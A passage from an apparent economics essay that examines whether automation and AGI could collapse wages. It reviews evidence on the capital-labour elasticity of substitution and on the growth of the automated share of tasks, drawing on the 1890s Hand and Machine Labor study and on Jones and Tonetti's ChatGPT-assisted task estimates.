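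Wages start to fall well before that point. In the factory they peak when machines do about 70 tasks. At 90 tasks they have fallen by 73 per cent, and at 92 they are about a fifth of their peak, exactly what the workers would earn without machines. Workers gain from the higher output, but past the peak they lose more by crowding into the few tasks that are left. The fall is steeper when tasks are stronger complements. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ε at 0.2 and ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until about 80 per cent of tasks are automated and then fall by about 85 per cent.

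A growing economy can build more machines, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. With Korinek and Suh's values for saving, depreciation and productivity, capital can grow at 18 per cent a year in the long run once machines do nearly everything. Up to an automation rate x of 9 per cent a year, faster automation raises wage growth, which equals x/(1−ε). Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. They also grow more slowly than output, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. Above 18 per cent, wages fall to the level of a machine's earnings and stay there. An economy that automates 1 per cent of its remaining tasks a year could therefore automate up to nine times as fast before further acceleration slowed wage growth.

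The other way the regime can end is for machines to take over the last task. The production function becomes Y = K + L, and in the example economy output roughly triples at once and then grows by 16 per cent a year. With the perfect substitutes of the last section, the same saving rate could not even replace worn-out machines. The results differ because a rise in σ leaves each machine as productive at the margin as before, whereas automating the last tasks lets a plentiful stock of machines do the tasks where labour was scarce. The tripling assumes that machines do the last and hardest tasks as well as the easy ones. If the hardest tasks needed ten times as much capital, the jump would be smaller.

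Economists disagree about how much work must be automated for growth to take off. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, without which growth cannot continue indefinitely, from supplementary work, which may include hospitality or the arts. Only bottleneck work has to be automated for output to grow in step with computing power. On this view, growth could take off while many people still do jobs that have not been automated.

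Restrepo also finds that total wages end up higher than before AGI, but the formal comparison is with an economy that has no computing power at all. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse, in which wages fall back to what people would earn without any automation. Neither result guarantees wages as high as today's. In both models, the labour share goes to zero if capital or computing power keeps growing. Trammell and Korinek add that we cannot use data from before full automation to determine how low wages would go, because different versions of the production function fit the same data and imply different wages afterwards.

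### How hard are the hardest tasks?

Whether automation reaches the last task depends on how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to perform them. The complexity of the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially, in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chips' performance. If complexity has no upper limit and tasks become rarer slowly enough as complexity rises (a Pareto distribution), this progress automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If there is a limit, perhaps because a human brain can only do so much computation, machines reach it on a definite date.

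They simulate four cases, all with an elasticity of 0.5 across tasks. Two use AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, without end | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep up |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up; growth reaches 18% |
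| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Rapid at first, then a long tail of hard tasks | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Even the business-as-usual scenario does not quite fit the Kaldor facts, which include a roughly constant labour share. The share starts at 66 per cent, and Korinek and Suh's long-run formula puts it at 57 per cent.

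The claim about warning depends on whether anyone could tell early on which kind of distribution the economy has. In the AGI scenarios, the number of remaining tasks falls in a straight line to zero. If that decline took 100 years, firms would automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks in the first year, the same as in business as usual. After 25 years the rate would be 1.3 per cent, a difference that would be hard to detect. It would reach 2 per cent after 50 years, pushing growth towards 4 per cent, and 10 per cent with ten years to go. That would give ample notice, but only because the decline is assumed to be linear. If many tasks were bunched just below the upper limit, the automation rate would stay low until shortly before full automation.

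The amount of warning also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo's 2025 chapter compares two extremes. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only once wages have risen to the cost of the computation, and wages in each occupation change without jumps. If the algorithms are missing, firms automate a task as soon as someone discovers how, and wages can drop suddenly, especially for workers who had no other tasks left.

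Korinek and Suh find that a fixed input such as minerals can end business as usual by itself. When minerals have a 10 per cent share of income, capital cannot accumulate for ever, so automation overtakes it and wages peak after about ten years. Real economies do use land and minerals, but the simulation includes no progress other than automation. By the same equations, general technical progress of little more than 0.1 per cent a year would keep labour scarcer than capital.

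### New tasks

So far the list of tasks has been fixed, but new tasks also appear over time, such as designing websites. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), *The Race between Man and Machine*, researchers can either find ways to automate existing tasks or invent new ones in which people have an advantage. When automation outpaces the invention of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper, which reduces the reward for automating more and increases the reward for inventing work for people. The two activities can therefore balance, and the economy can grow steadily with a constant share of tasks automated. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate everything.

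Trammell and Korinek accept that new tasks have been important, and warn that anyone who extrapolates automation from a fixed list of tasks may badly underestimate the distance to transformative AI. But they argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and that every task a person could do, including those nobody has thought of yet, uses some combination of them. Machines that match all these abilities can also do all the new tasks. Korinek and Suh make the same point with "atomistic" tasks, small steps such as reading a text or judging whether it meets a goal. Writing instructions for AI systems is a new occupation, but it consists of steps that people took long before such systems existed.

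This reply seems right about what machines could eventually do. It is less informative about timing, because a machine that matches human abilities may still cost more than a person, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's condition concerns cost. It also doesn't show that new tasks were unimportant in the past, when machines matched only a few human abilities and displaced workers could usually find work that no machine could do. The long record of new work replacing old is therefore weak evidence about machines with the full range of human abilities.

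Jones and Tonetti have a more technical objection. If all tasks are essential, adding one can easily reduce output, because labour must cover one more weak link. They prefer to keep the list of tasks fixed and count inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. How fast the automated share has risen therefore depends partly on whether website design counts as a new task or a new way to do an old one.

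People might also choose to reserve some jobs for humans even though machines could do them. Korinek and Suh consider such "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible.

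## Has the elasticity of substitution risen?

If substitutability means σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, the claim about history requires σ to have risen over the generations. A takeoff driven by capital accumulation and better machines also requires σ to exceed one. Economists have published thousands of estimates since the 1960s, most of them below one. Studies that track σ over time have reached conflicting conclusions about whether it has risen or fallen.

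### Estimates of the level

Nobody can observe σ directly. Most economists infer it from the rule that a profit-maximising firm hires workers until the last one adds just enough output to cover the wage. With a CES production function, the rule becomes

ln(Y/L) = constant + σ ln w + (1−σ) ln A_L

where w is the wage in units of output. If technology stays the same, wages rise by 10 per cent and output per worker rises by 5 per cent, then σ is about 0.5. A similar rule holds for capital and its rental price r:

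ln(Y/K) = constant + σ ln r + (1−σ) ln A_K

The two equations should give the same σ, but they don't. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. Those based on wages average 1.1, and those based on the rental price of capital average 0.5.

Technology probably explains part of the gap. Economists cannot observe A_L, and wages tend to be high where workers are productive. Suppose A_L is 8 per cent higher wherever wages are 10 per cent higher. An economist who leaves A_L out of the wage equation will then estimate σ + 0.8(1−σ), so if the true σ is 0.5, the estimate will be 0.9. This error pulls the estimate towards one, probably most in comparisons between countries, because rich countries have both higher wages and more productive workers. Official statistics rarely include the rental prices used in the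 capital equation, so economists have to construct them, and random errors in the constructed prices pull that equation's estimate towards zero.

Published estimates are also a biased selection. Researchers discard negative estimates of σ because they make no sense, but publish estimates that are too high by the same amount because those look plausible. Gechert and colleagues calculate that positive estimates are six times as likely to be published as negative ones. In a narrow band around the usual threshold for statistical significance, 30 estimates lie above the threshold and only 9 below. Correcting for this selection reduces the average from 0.9 to 0.5, and most of the correction methods they tried give an average between 0.4 and 0.6.

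Their preferred figure is lower still, at 0.3. To reach it, they also prioritise comparisons between industries over those between countries, and estimates that use the capital equation. Both choices are reasonable, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.6, and errors in rental prices may account for some of the difference. An elasticity of about 0.5 is the safer summary. Both figures' confidence intervals exclude a σ of one.

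Evidence from individual factories agrees. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval compared American manufacturing plants in high-wage and low-wage areas. They then combined the plants' responses with shifts of production between plants to estimate σ for the whole manufacturing sector at 0.5 to 0.7. *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?* (Knoblach and Stöckl, 2019) gathered 852 estimates for the American economy as a whole from 49 studies. The most common values are just below one, but many estimates are around 0.3 and 0.7.

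### The dispute over Piketty's elasticity

Two well-known explanations for the recent fall in the labour share require σ to be above one. Piketty argued that capital had grown faster than income and had therefore received a growing share of income. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued in 2014 that investment goods had become cheaper around the world and that firms had used them to replace workers. They estimated σ at about 1.3. Both explanations fail if σ is below one, because more and cheaper capital then raises the labour share.

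Growiec and Mućk (2015), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, point out that studies comparing countries tend to put σ at 1.2 to 1.3, while studies of American time series and firms tend to put it at 0.6 to 0.7. Unobserved technology distorts comparisons between countries most, which counts against the higher figures. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short, whose work Gechert and colleagues cite, traced Karabarbounis and Neiman's high estimate to similar biases.

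Piketty's inference also holds only if technology does not itself change income shares. In the factory from the last section, automation raised the capital share and gave the owner a reason to buy more machines. Partway through those purchases, the factory had more capital and a higher capital share than at the start. An economist who ignored the automation would conclude that σ was above one, although it was 0.5 throughout.

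A further objection concerns depreciation. Piketty's argument is about net income, after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out capital, but most estimates of σ use gross output. Writing F for output and subscripts for marginal products, John Hicks's original definition of the elasticity is

σ = F_K F_L / (F × F_KL)

where F_KL measures how much an extra machine adds to the productivity of a worker. Subtracting depreciation lowers F and F_K but leaves F_L and F_KL as they were. The result is

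net σ = gross σ × (capital's share of net income ÷ capital's share of gross income)

In the example economy used earlier, capital takes a third of gross income, is worth three years of output and wears out at 5 per cent a year. Capital's share of net income is therefore about 22 per cent, so the net elasticity is only 65 per cent of the gross one. A gross σ of 1.3 becomes a net σ of 0.84. For Piketty's argument to hold, the gross σ would have to be at least 1.55. Gechert and colleagues find that the few studies of the net elasticity do report values about 0.4 lower.

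This last objection affects Piketty's argument more than the argument about takeoff. The growth models count depreciation separately, so the relevant threshold is a gross elasticity above one. The objections about technology apply to both arguments.

### Estimates of change over time

The apparently strongest evidence for a long rise in σ comes from American manufacturing. *Empirical Essays on the Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Change, and Economic Growth* (Pereira, 2003) reviews studies that put σ near zero in the nineteenth century, near one in the middle of the twentieth, and above one towards its end. In one of these studies, Paul Uselding estimated that changes in σ accounted for 38 to 50 per cent of the growth in manufacturing labour productivity from 1839 to 1899.

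However, this sequence combines studies that used different methods, and the choice of equation alone can change an estimate by 0.5. Murray Brown and John de Cani applied a single approach to several periods and found no overall rise. They estimated σ in the United States at 0.55 for 1890–1918, 0.31 for 1919–1937 and 0.47 for 1938–1958.

Pereira also produced new estimates from national data on output, capital and labour. The series start in 1870 for Britain and in 1890 for the United States and Japan, and end in the early 1990s. He fitted production functions to these quantities, without using wages or rental prices, and compared the years before the Second World War with those after it. His preferred method uses a Box–Cox function, which here amounts to a CES function with an extra constant.

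| Country | Box–Cox, before the war | Box–Cox, after the war | Ordinary CES, before | Ordinary CES, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.93 | 1.49 | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| Britain | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 1.38 |
| Japan | 0.71 | 2.95 | 1.21 | 0.49 |

The Box–Cox estimates rise in all three countries, as the hypothesis predicts. The ordinary CES estimates fall in two of them. The CES estimates here come from the version with a time trend and unrestricted returns to scale; other versions gave negative elasticities, which are impossible.

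Pereira had good reason to distrust the CES results. When he generated artificial data from a Cobb–Douglas economy, where σ is one by construction, the CES method often failed to recover that value and sometimes returned impossible ones. But the Box–Cox results also have problems. The extra constant implies that an economy can produce output with no capital and no workers. In the post-war estimates for the United States and Japan, one of the two inputs has a negative weight, which implies that adding more of it reduces output. The confidence interval for post-war Britain runs from about 0.4 to 18. A second American dataset gives a post-war σ of 1.67 with sensible weights, but it starts in 1929 and provides no pre-war figure.

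Growiec and Mućk find instead that σ has fallen in the United States since 1948. They jointly estimated equations for output, capital's share and labour's share, and allowed σ to vary with the state of the economy. In most versions σ was 0.8 to 0.85 until the mid-1980s and then fell to about 0.7. Some of their other calculations put the average after 2000 as low as 0.48.

They assumed a formula linking σ to another quantity, such as capital per unit of effective labour (workers multiplied by A_L), and estimated the strength of that link rather than a separate σ for each year. In their main results, σ rises with capital per unit of effective labour, and because this ratio has declined since the 1980s, σ declines too. In two versions of the model, the ratio would have to be about 40 per cent above its benchmark level for σ to pass one. In a third, the formula prevents σ from ever crossing one.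 Because these results depend so much on the assumed formula, the fall since the 1980s is better evidence against a clear rise than for a definite decline. Oberfield and Raval's plant data also show a slight fall in σ in manufacturing since 1970.

The most recent estimates, from Feder (2025), *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change*, cover 32 rich countries from 1994 to 2019. Feder lets the parameters of a CES function vary from year to year and finds no common direction in σ across countries. Most countries have a σ below one, but the United States, Britain, Japan, Italy and several others have periods above one. Averaged over all countries and years, changes in σ since 1994 raised output by only about 1 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for changes in how much output depends on each input.

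It is hard to know what these figures measure. Feder calculates what labour's share would be in a Cobb–Douglas economy and attributes the gap between that benchmark and the actual share to σ. The benchmark works out as

wL / (wL + rK)

If wages and capital income add up to total output, this equals the actual labour share, whatever the value of σ. Any gap between the two must then come from the way Feder rescales capital and labour, or from income data that do not sum to output. The method also implied negative elasticities for some years in six countries, which Feder left out. The data end in 2019, so they could not reflect generative AI even if the method were sound.

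Another way to look for a trend is to compare estimates from many studies and check whether newer data give higher values. Gechert and colleagues did this, allowing for differences in method, and found that σ rises by about 0.004 a year on average. The estimates varied with the date of the data but not with the year of publication, which suggests that changing fashions among economists did not cause the rise.

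This is the best evidence for a slow rise in σ. At this rate, σ would take about 175 years to rise from 0.3 to one. It could take longer, because the regression uses the logarithm of the date, which makes the fitted rise slow down over time. The comparison also mixes countries and industries, so it doesn't measure how σ changes within one economy as it develops.

If σ rises with economic development, it should also be higher in rich countries today. John Duffy and Chris Papageorgiou reported this pattern in 2000 from a sample of 82 countries, with σ above one in the rich countries and below one in the poor ones. But in the larger collection, estimates for developing countries are no lower than others once method is taken into account, and estimates for European countries are about 0.1 higher.

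### Why a trend is hard to identify

These disagreements have a cause that better statistics alone cannot remove. In 1978 Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved what economists call the impossibility theorem: data on an economy's output, inputs and prices cannot reveal both σ and the bias of technical change, unless one assumes something about how technology develops. The bias here is the difference between the growth rates of A_L and A_K. Call it b. Subtracting one of the two equations above from the other, and writing the result in growth rates, gives

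growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (1−σ) × b

Suppose that capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year and the wage rises by 1.5 per cent a year relative to the rental price of capital. These numbers fit equally well with a σ of 0.5 and a b of 2.5 per cent, a σ of 0.8 and a b of 4 per cent, or a σ of 1.25 and a b of −0.5 per cent. The third σ would put the economy on the other side of the threshold for a takeoff from the first two.

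Changes over time are just as ambiguous, because a large rise in σ can produce the same data as a small slowdown in labour-augmenting progress, b. If growth in the relative wage rises from 1.5 to about 1.9 per cent, σ may have increased from 0.5 to 0.8 while b stayed at 2.5 per cent, or σ may have stayed at 0.5 while b fell to 2.1 per cent.

Economists have to restrict b to estimate σ, and the restriction can determine the result. Assuming neutral technical change sets b to zero, which gives a σ of 1.33 for the first set of numbers. Pereira makes this assumption, although he estimates σ from output rather than wages, so a change in the pace of labour-augmenting progress could look like a change in σ in his results. Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technical change make little difference to the level of σ on average across the literature. But a bias that changes over time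 can still create an apparent trend, even if it doesn't affect the average estimate.

Growiec and Mućk's main results assume that only labour-augmenting technology improves. When they also let A_K change, σ still tends to fall, but the turning point around 1980 disappears and the link between σ and capital is no longer statistically significant in the three-equation estimates. Their estimates then show A_K shrinking over time, which they suspect is a mistake caused by weak investment since 1980. But automation makes A_K shrink in the task model of Aghion and colleagues, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that it did shrink in American business. The version that Growiec and Mućk trust less may therefore be closer to the truth.

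More generally, an economist who holds b fixed will mistake any change in the pace of automation for a change in σ, because in the task model σ is constant and b depends on how quickly firms automate tasks. The estimates then mix the two meanings of substitutability, which are easy to separate in theory. This is one reason to give extra weight to Oberfield and Raval's approach, which compares plants facing different wages in the same year and so needs no assumption about how technology changes between years. However, it covers only manufacturing in recent decades.

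Estimates of σ also depend on the time scale they cover. A firm that owns a machine built for a crew of four may have to keep four workers until it replaces the machine, however much wages rise. In Gechert and colleagues' collection, explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. About 70 per cent of the estimates in the collection are meant to describe the long run but come from methods that do not adjust for it. Comparing an early study of year-to-year changes with a later study of changes over decades could therefore make σ appear to have risen when it had not.

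The long-run elasticity is the relevant one for the claim about warning, but it takes a long time to measure. Economists estimate it by averaging data over long intervals or by looking for stable relationships between slow-moving series. If σ had risen sharply five years ago, such an estimate would hardly have changed. A short-run estimate would respond sooner, but it would also reflect business cycles and delays in replacing equipment.

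### What could make σ change

σ can also change for reasons that have little to do with what machines can do. Hicks described three ways in which an economy substitutes capital for labour. Firms can switch between known methods of production, inventors can add new methods, and consumers can switch between goods that need different amounts of labour. Knoblach and Stöckl build on this by separating the elasticity inside an industry, which depends on technology, from the elasticity of the whole economy, which also depends on what people buy. Institutions influence both. A law that makes dismissals expensive, for example, could lower the σ that economists measure without any change in technology. They conclude that σ is not a fixed feature of an economy, and add that little is known about why it changes over time.

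Oberfield and Raval's framework makes the role of consumers precise. If every industry has the same elasticity between capital and labour, σ_industry, then for the economy as a whole

σ = (1−χ) × σ_industry + χ × η

Here η is the elasticity of substitution between the goods of different industries, or how readily buyers switch between them when prices change. The weight χ measures how much industries differ in their use of capital. It equals the variance of capital shares across industries divided by a(1−a), where a is the average capital share.

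Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size, with capital shares of 20 and 40 per cent. The average is 30 per cent, and χ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. With σ_industry at 0.5 and η at 1, σ for the economy is 0.52. If buyers become much more willing to switch between the two goods, so that η rises to 4, σ rises to 0.67. This happens because buyers now move more of their spending to the good that needs less labour when wages rise, even though machines have become no better at replacing workers.

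So even if a rise in σ were well measured, researchers would still need to find its source. If it came from spending shifting between industries, it could continue only as long as industries differed in their use of capital, and it would be little evidence about whether machines could take over the remaining work. A rise within industries would be closer to what the hypothesis describes. Separating the two requires data on individual industries or plants, which rarely go back far enough to test a two-century trend.

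## How fast has the share of automated tasks grown?

If substitutability means β, the automated share, the claim about history looks much safer. Machines do a great deal of work that people did in 1800, and people have taken very little of it back. The pace is uncertain. A steady pace would suggest that the next few decades will resemble the last few, while an accelerating one might be the advance signal that the claim about warning depends on. No statistical office publishes β, so economists have to list tasks and decide who or what performs each one.

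### Hand and machine work in the 1890s

In 1894 the US Congress asked for a study of how machinery affected labour, while people who remembered the old methods were still alive. Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, sent agents to find pairs of producers that made the same article, one using hand methods and the other machine methods. The agents listed every task in order and noted who did it, how long it took, and which tools and source of power the worker used. The *Hand and Machine Labor* study took five years and filled two dense volumes. Wright thought it was impossible to aggregate the results.

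Economists made little use of the study until Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitised it in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*. Their analysis covers 610 pairs of manufacturers, with 7,152 hand tasks and 12,473 machine tasks. In one pair, a bespoke shoemaker and a factory both made men's laced shoes. The shoemaker's work involved 72 tasks and the factory's involved 173, 80 of which used steam-powered machines. Factory workers still sorted leather by eye and cut many of the parts with scissors and knives.

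Across all the pairs, hand producers used steam or water power for about 3 per cent of their tasks, and machine producers for 48 per cent. The agents also recorded which hand task corresponded to which machine task:

| What happened to the task | Share of hand tasks | Share of machine tasks | Machine tasks using steam or water power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 67% | 46% | 47% |
| Split into several | 13% | 15% | 62% |
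| Combined with others | 11% | 4% | 81% |
| Split and recombined | 4% | 2% | 66% |
| Disappeared | 4% | – | – |
| New | – | 33% | 37% |

Machine producers needed on average about one seventh of the working time that hand producers needed to make the same quantity of goods. Among tasks that stayed the same, switching to steam power was associated with a 57 to 68 per cent reduction in working time, beyond what the factory saved on its other tasks. Only about 42 per cent of these tasks gained steam power, so steam accounts for roughly a quarter of the average saving. Much of the rest probably came from the division of labour. The typical hand worker did two of the listed tasks, while the typical factory worker repeated just one.

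The sevenfold figure also leaves out some labour. The study counted only people who worked directly on the product or supervised it, and ignored those who built the machines. The shoemaker spent 54 minutes per pair of shoes carving lasts, the wooden forms that give shoes their shape, while the factory bought its lasts from another firm. The hand and machine methods the study compared were also not a random sample of American industry.

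A third of the factories' tasks were new, such as tending steam engines, supervising workers and inspecting finished goods. These took 16 per cent of production time, whereas the hand tasks that disappeared had taken only 3 per cent. Atack and colleagues conclude that adding and dropping tasks raised the demand for labour on balance. However, the production time for each pair of shoes had shrunk sevenfold, so the new tasks took only about 2 per cent of the original time, no more than the abandoned tasks had. Manufacturing employment grew because output grew enormously.

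The study compares two methods instead of two dates, so it gives no annual rate. If a typical manufacturer took 60 years to move from the hand method to the machine method, it would have mechanised about 1 per cent of its remaining tasks a year. Mechanisation is also a looser standard than automation. The man who ran a leather-trimming machine still held every shoe against the blade, and could ruin the shoe with one careless movement. The usual estimate of β for 1950 is 33 per cent, but it counts only tasks performed without people, so joining these figures to the modern ones would make β appear to fall.

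### American business since 1950

Jones and Tonetti made that estimate by using ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that looks up sources and writes reports, to search the historical literature. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle perform and that already existed at the start of the period. They then asked it to estimate, at intervals of about ten years, how far firms had automated each task, with partial automation given as a percentage such as 10 or 85 per cent. The automated share is the simple average of these percentages over all the tasks.

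This gives the following series for American private business. Each rate in the last column is the logarithm of the ratio of people's starting share to their ending share, divided by the number of years. The final rate, for example, is ln(28/19)/23.

| Year | Automated share (β) | Tasks left to people | Automation rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | – |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 1.6% a year |
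| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 1.9% a year |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 1.7% a year |

The automation rate has not accelerated. Its small rise and fall mean little, because rounding in the shares could put the last figure anywhere between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent. In percentage points, automation has slowed, with β rising by 22 points in the first 25 years, 17 in the next 25 and 9 in the last 23.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the tasks left to people may either run out on a definite date or form a long tail of ever harder ones. The record looks more like the long tail of the business-as-usual scenario than like the straight-line decline that ends in AGI. If β had kept rising by 22 points every 25 years, people would have had 23 per cent of tasks left in 2000 and less than 3 per cent in 2023, but they actually had 28 and 19 per cent. The curve's shape is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a language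 model that has little information about particular tasks in particular decades might produce a smooth, flattening curve anyway.

The sectors differ a good deal:

| Sector | Period | Automation rate | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 12.8% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
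| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Machines now do more than 85 per cent of the tasks in computers and electronics, but only about half of those in retail. Agriculture's automation rate has stayed around 2 per cent since 1950, with a slight slowdown since 2000. Rates have generally been steady, but software's rose substantially over the period and passed 4 per cent. This rise is weak evidence that AI has begun to accelerate automation, because "software" here is the official category for publishing, which also includes newspapers and books and produces less than 2 per cent of American output. The data also end in 2017, before language models could write useful code.

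### What automation added to growth

Jones and Tonetti use the automation rate to calculate how fast machines and people have each improved at their tasks. They start with their growth rates for private business, which are 2.3 per cent a year for A_L and −1.0 per cent for A_K. Weighting these by the average income shares of labour (65 per cent) and capital (35 per cent) gives TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year, allowing for rounding.

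A_L can grow for three reasons. People may get better at their tasks, at a rate g_H. Other progress, z, may raise the productivity of every task. And automation adds x/(1−ε), as in the simple task model. With the automation rate x at 1.7 per cent and the elasticity across tasks ε at 0.3, that comes to 2.4 percentage points, so

g_H + z ≤ 2.3 − 2.4 = −0.1 per cent a year

On these figures, automation explains all the growth in A_L, and people have not become any better at the tasks they still do. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the official TFP statistics already allow for better education, and Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

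Machines must then account for TFP growth. If they improve at their tasks at a rate g_M,

TFP growth = (g_H + z) + capital share × (g_M − g_H)

With TFP growth of 1.2 per cent and a capital share of 0.35, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. (The rounded figures give 3.7.) In the other sectors the minimum gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers and electronics.

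These figures are limits instead of exact values because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. They support this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as calculation, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The 1890s data offer some independent support. Hand tasks that factories later split into several steps had taken 19 per cent of working time but made up only 13 per cent of tasks, and factories used power for 62 per cent of the resulting steps. Tasks that stayed the same had taken less time than average, and factories used power for fewer of them.

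To judge how much growth depended on automation, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. The machines' work would have become ever cheaper and, because tasks are gross complements, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, whereas it reached 42 per cent in 2023. Better machines would then have affected an ever smaller part of total costs. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 per cent. Over 73 years TFP would have risen by about 12 per cent, but it more than doubled.

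The 87 per cent figure depends on the date at which the calculation stops automation. The gain from automating a task grows as the machine improves, so automation accounts for more of the growth when the date is earlier. When Jones and Tonetti stop automation in 1987 instead, the loss is 57 per cent of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50 per cent in retail and software, and 20 per cent in computers. The calculation also assumes that inventors would not have changed what they worked on. If they had been unable to automate more tasks, they might have put more effort into helping people do the remaining ones, and the loss would have been smaller.

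### How much the results depend on the inputs

The accounting rests on two uncertain numbers, the elasticity across tasks and the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti report how the results for private business change with each of them:

| Elasticity across tasks (ε) | Automation rate | Minimum gap between machines and people | Minimum loss of TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 2.2 points a year | 57% |
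| 0.3 | 1.7% | 3.6 points a year | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 6.2 points a year | 134% |
| 0.3 | 0.85% | 0.1 points a year | not reported |

The published figures have changed because of the choice of elasticity. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and reported a gap of 6.2 points and a loss of 134 per cent. Balsinde's summary of their February talk, in *Past Automation and Future*, gives a gap of about 5 points and attributes around half of growth to automation. The March draft lowered the elasticity to 0.3 but kept the same automation rate and the same historical evidence on tasks. Its results for an elasticity of 0.5 match January's.

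A loss of 134 per cent is hard to believe. It implies that without further automation TFP would have fallen after 1950, even as machines improved, because people and general technology together would have declined by 0.9 per cent a year. An elasticity of 0.5 and an automation rate of 1.7 per cent are therefore probably not both right. Jones and Tonetti responded by choosing a lower elasticity. They could just as reasonably have suspected that firms had automated fewer tasks than ChatGPT estimated.

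The numbers have probably changed again since March. Jones showed slightly different simulations of future growth in slides from May 2026. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), quotes an elasticity of 0.2 from the paper. With an automation rate of 1.7 per cent, that elasticity would put the minimum gap at just under 3 points.

The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum gap in private business is close to zero, and we can no longer conclude from the data that machines improved faster than people. An economy that started with a β of 33 per cent in 1950 would have reached 81 per cent by 2023 at the estimated rate and 64 per cent at half that rate, and few people could say with confidence which figure better describes American business.

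Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this weakness. They call the measurement heroic, and in January they warned that relying on ChatGPT was the "weak link" in their results. Slides for a talk that month, *Past Automation and Future AI*, mention Google's Gemini as a check, and Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to obtain standard errors. The instructions also need correcting, because those for the car industry tell ChatGPT to take into account the fraction of farms that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agricultural version. The mistake may not have affected the results, but it shows that the series is still preliminary.

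The automated share depends on what counts as one task, and a better language model would not settle that. The instructions for the car industry suggest engine assembly, tyre attachment and windscreen installation as tasks, and factory management as another, possibly with subtasks. Dividing office work as finely as assembly work would give a longer list with a lower automated share. Suppose that machines did 33 of 100 listed tasks in 1950 and 81 in 2023, and that a more detailed list adds 50 office tasks that people did throughout. β then rises from 22 to 54 per cent, and the automation rate is 0.7 per cent a year instead of 1.7. Such a change in the list would be enough to remove the gap between machines and people, even though the history of car factories would be the same.

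### Work that did not exist in 1950

The list also leaves out tasks that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers, because Jones and Tonetti count inventions as new procedures for old tasks. But if people do most of the new tasks, a fixed list overstates the share of tasks that have been automated.

The *Hand and Machine Labor* study gives an idea of how much this could matter. In the factories of the 1890s, new tasks made up a third of all tasks, and machines did 37 per cent of them. If both figures also held in 2023, the automated share that year would be 66 per cent instead of 81, and the average automation rate since 1950 would be just under 1 per cent a year.

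About 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had kinds of jobs that the US Census Bureau's 1940 index of job titles did not list, according to *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2022). The paper dates new kinds of work by comparing the Bureau's indexes from 1940 to 2018. It also uses patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's work from inventions that make its workers more useful.

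This does not mean that 60 per cent of tasks are new, since many new jobs, such as installing solar panels, combine old tasks. But it would be surprising if so many new jobs had added no new tasks, and an estimated automation rate that ignores new tasks is probably too high.

Autor and colleagues also find that inventions that automate work reduced demand for labour more strongly after 1980 than before, while inventions that assist workers did not raise it more strongly. The balance between automation and new work therefore seems to have shifted against labour, even though ChatGPT's automation rate hardly changed. This balance could be a more informative early signal than β alone, because wages and labour's share of income respond to both automation and new work.

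### Has the pattern of automation changed?

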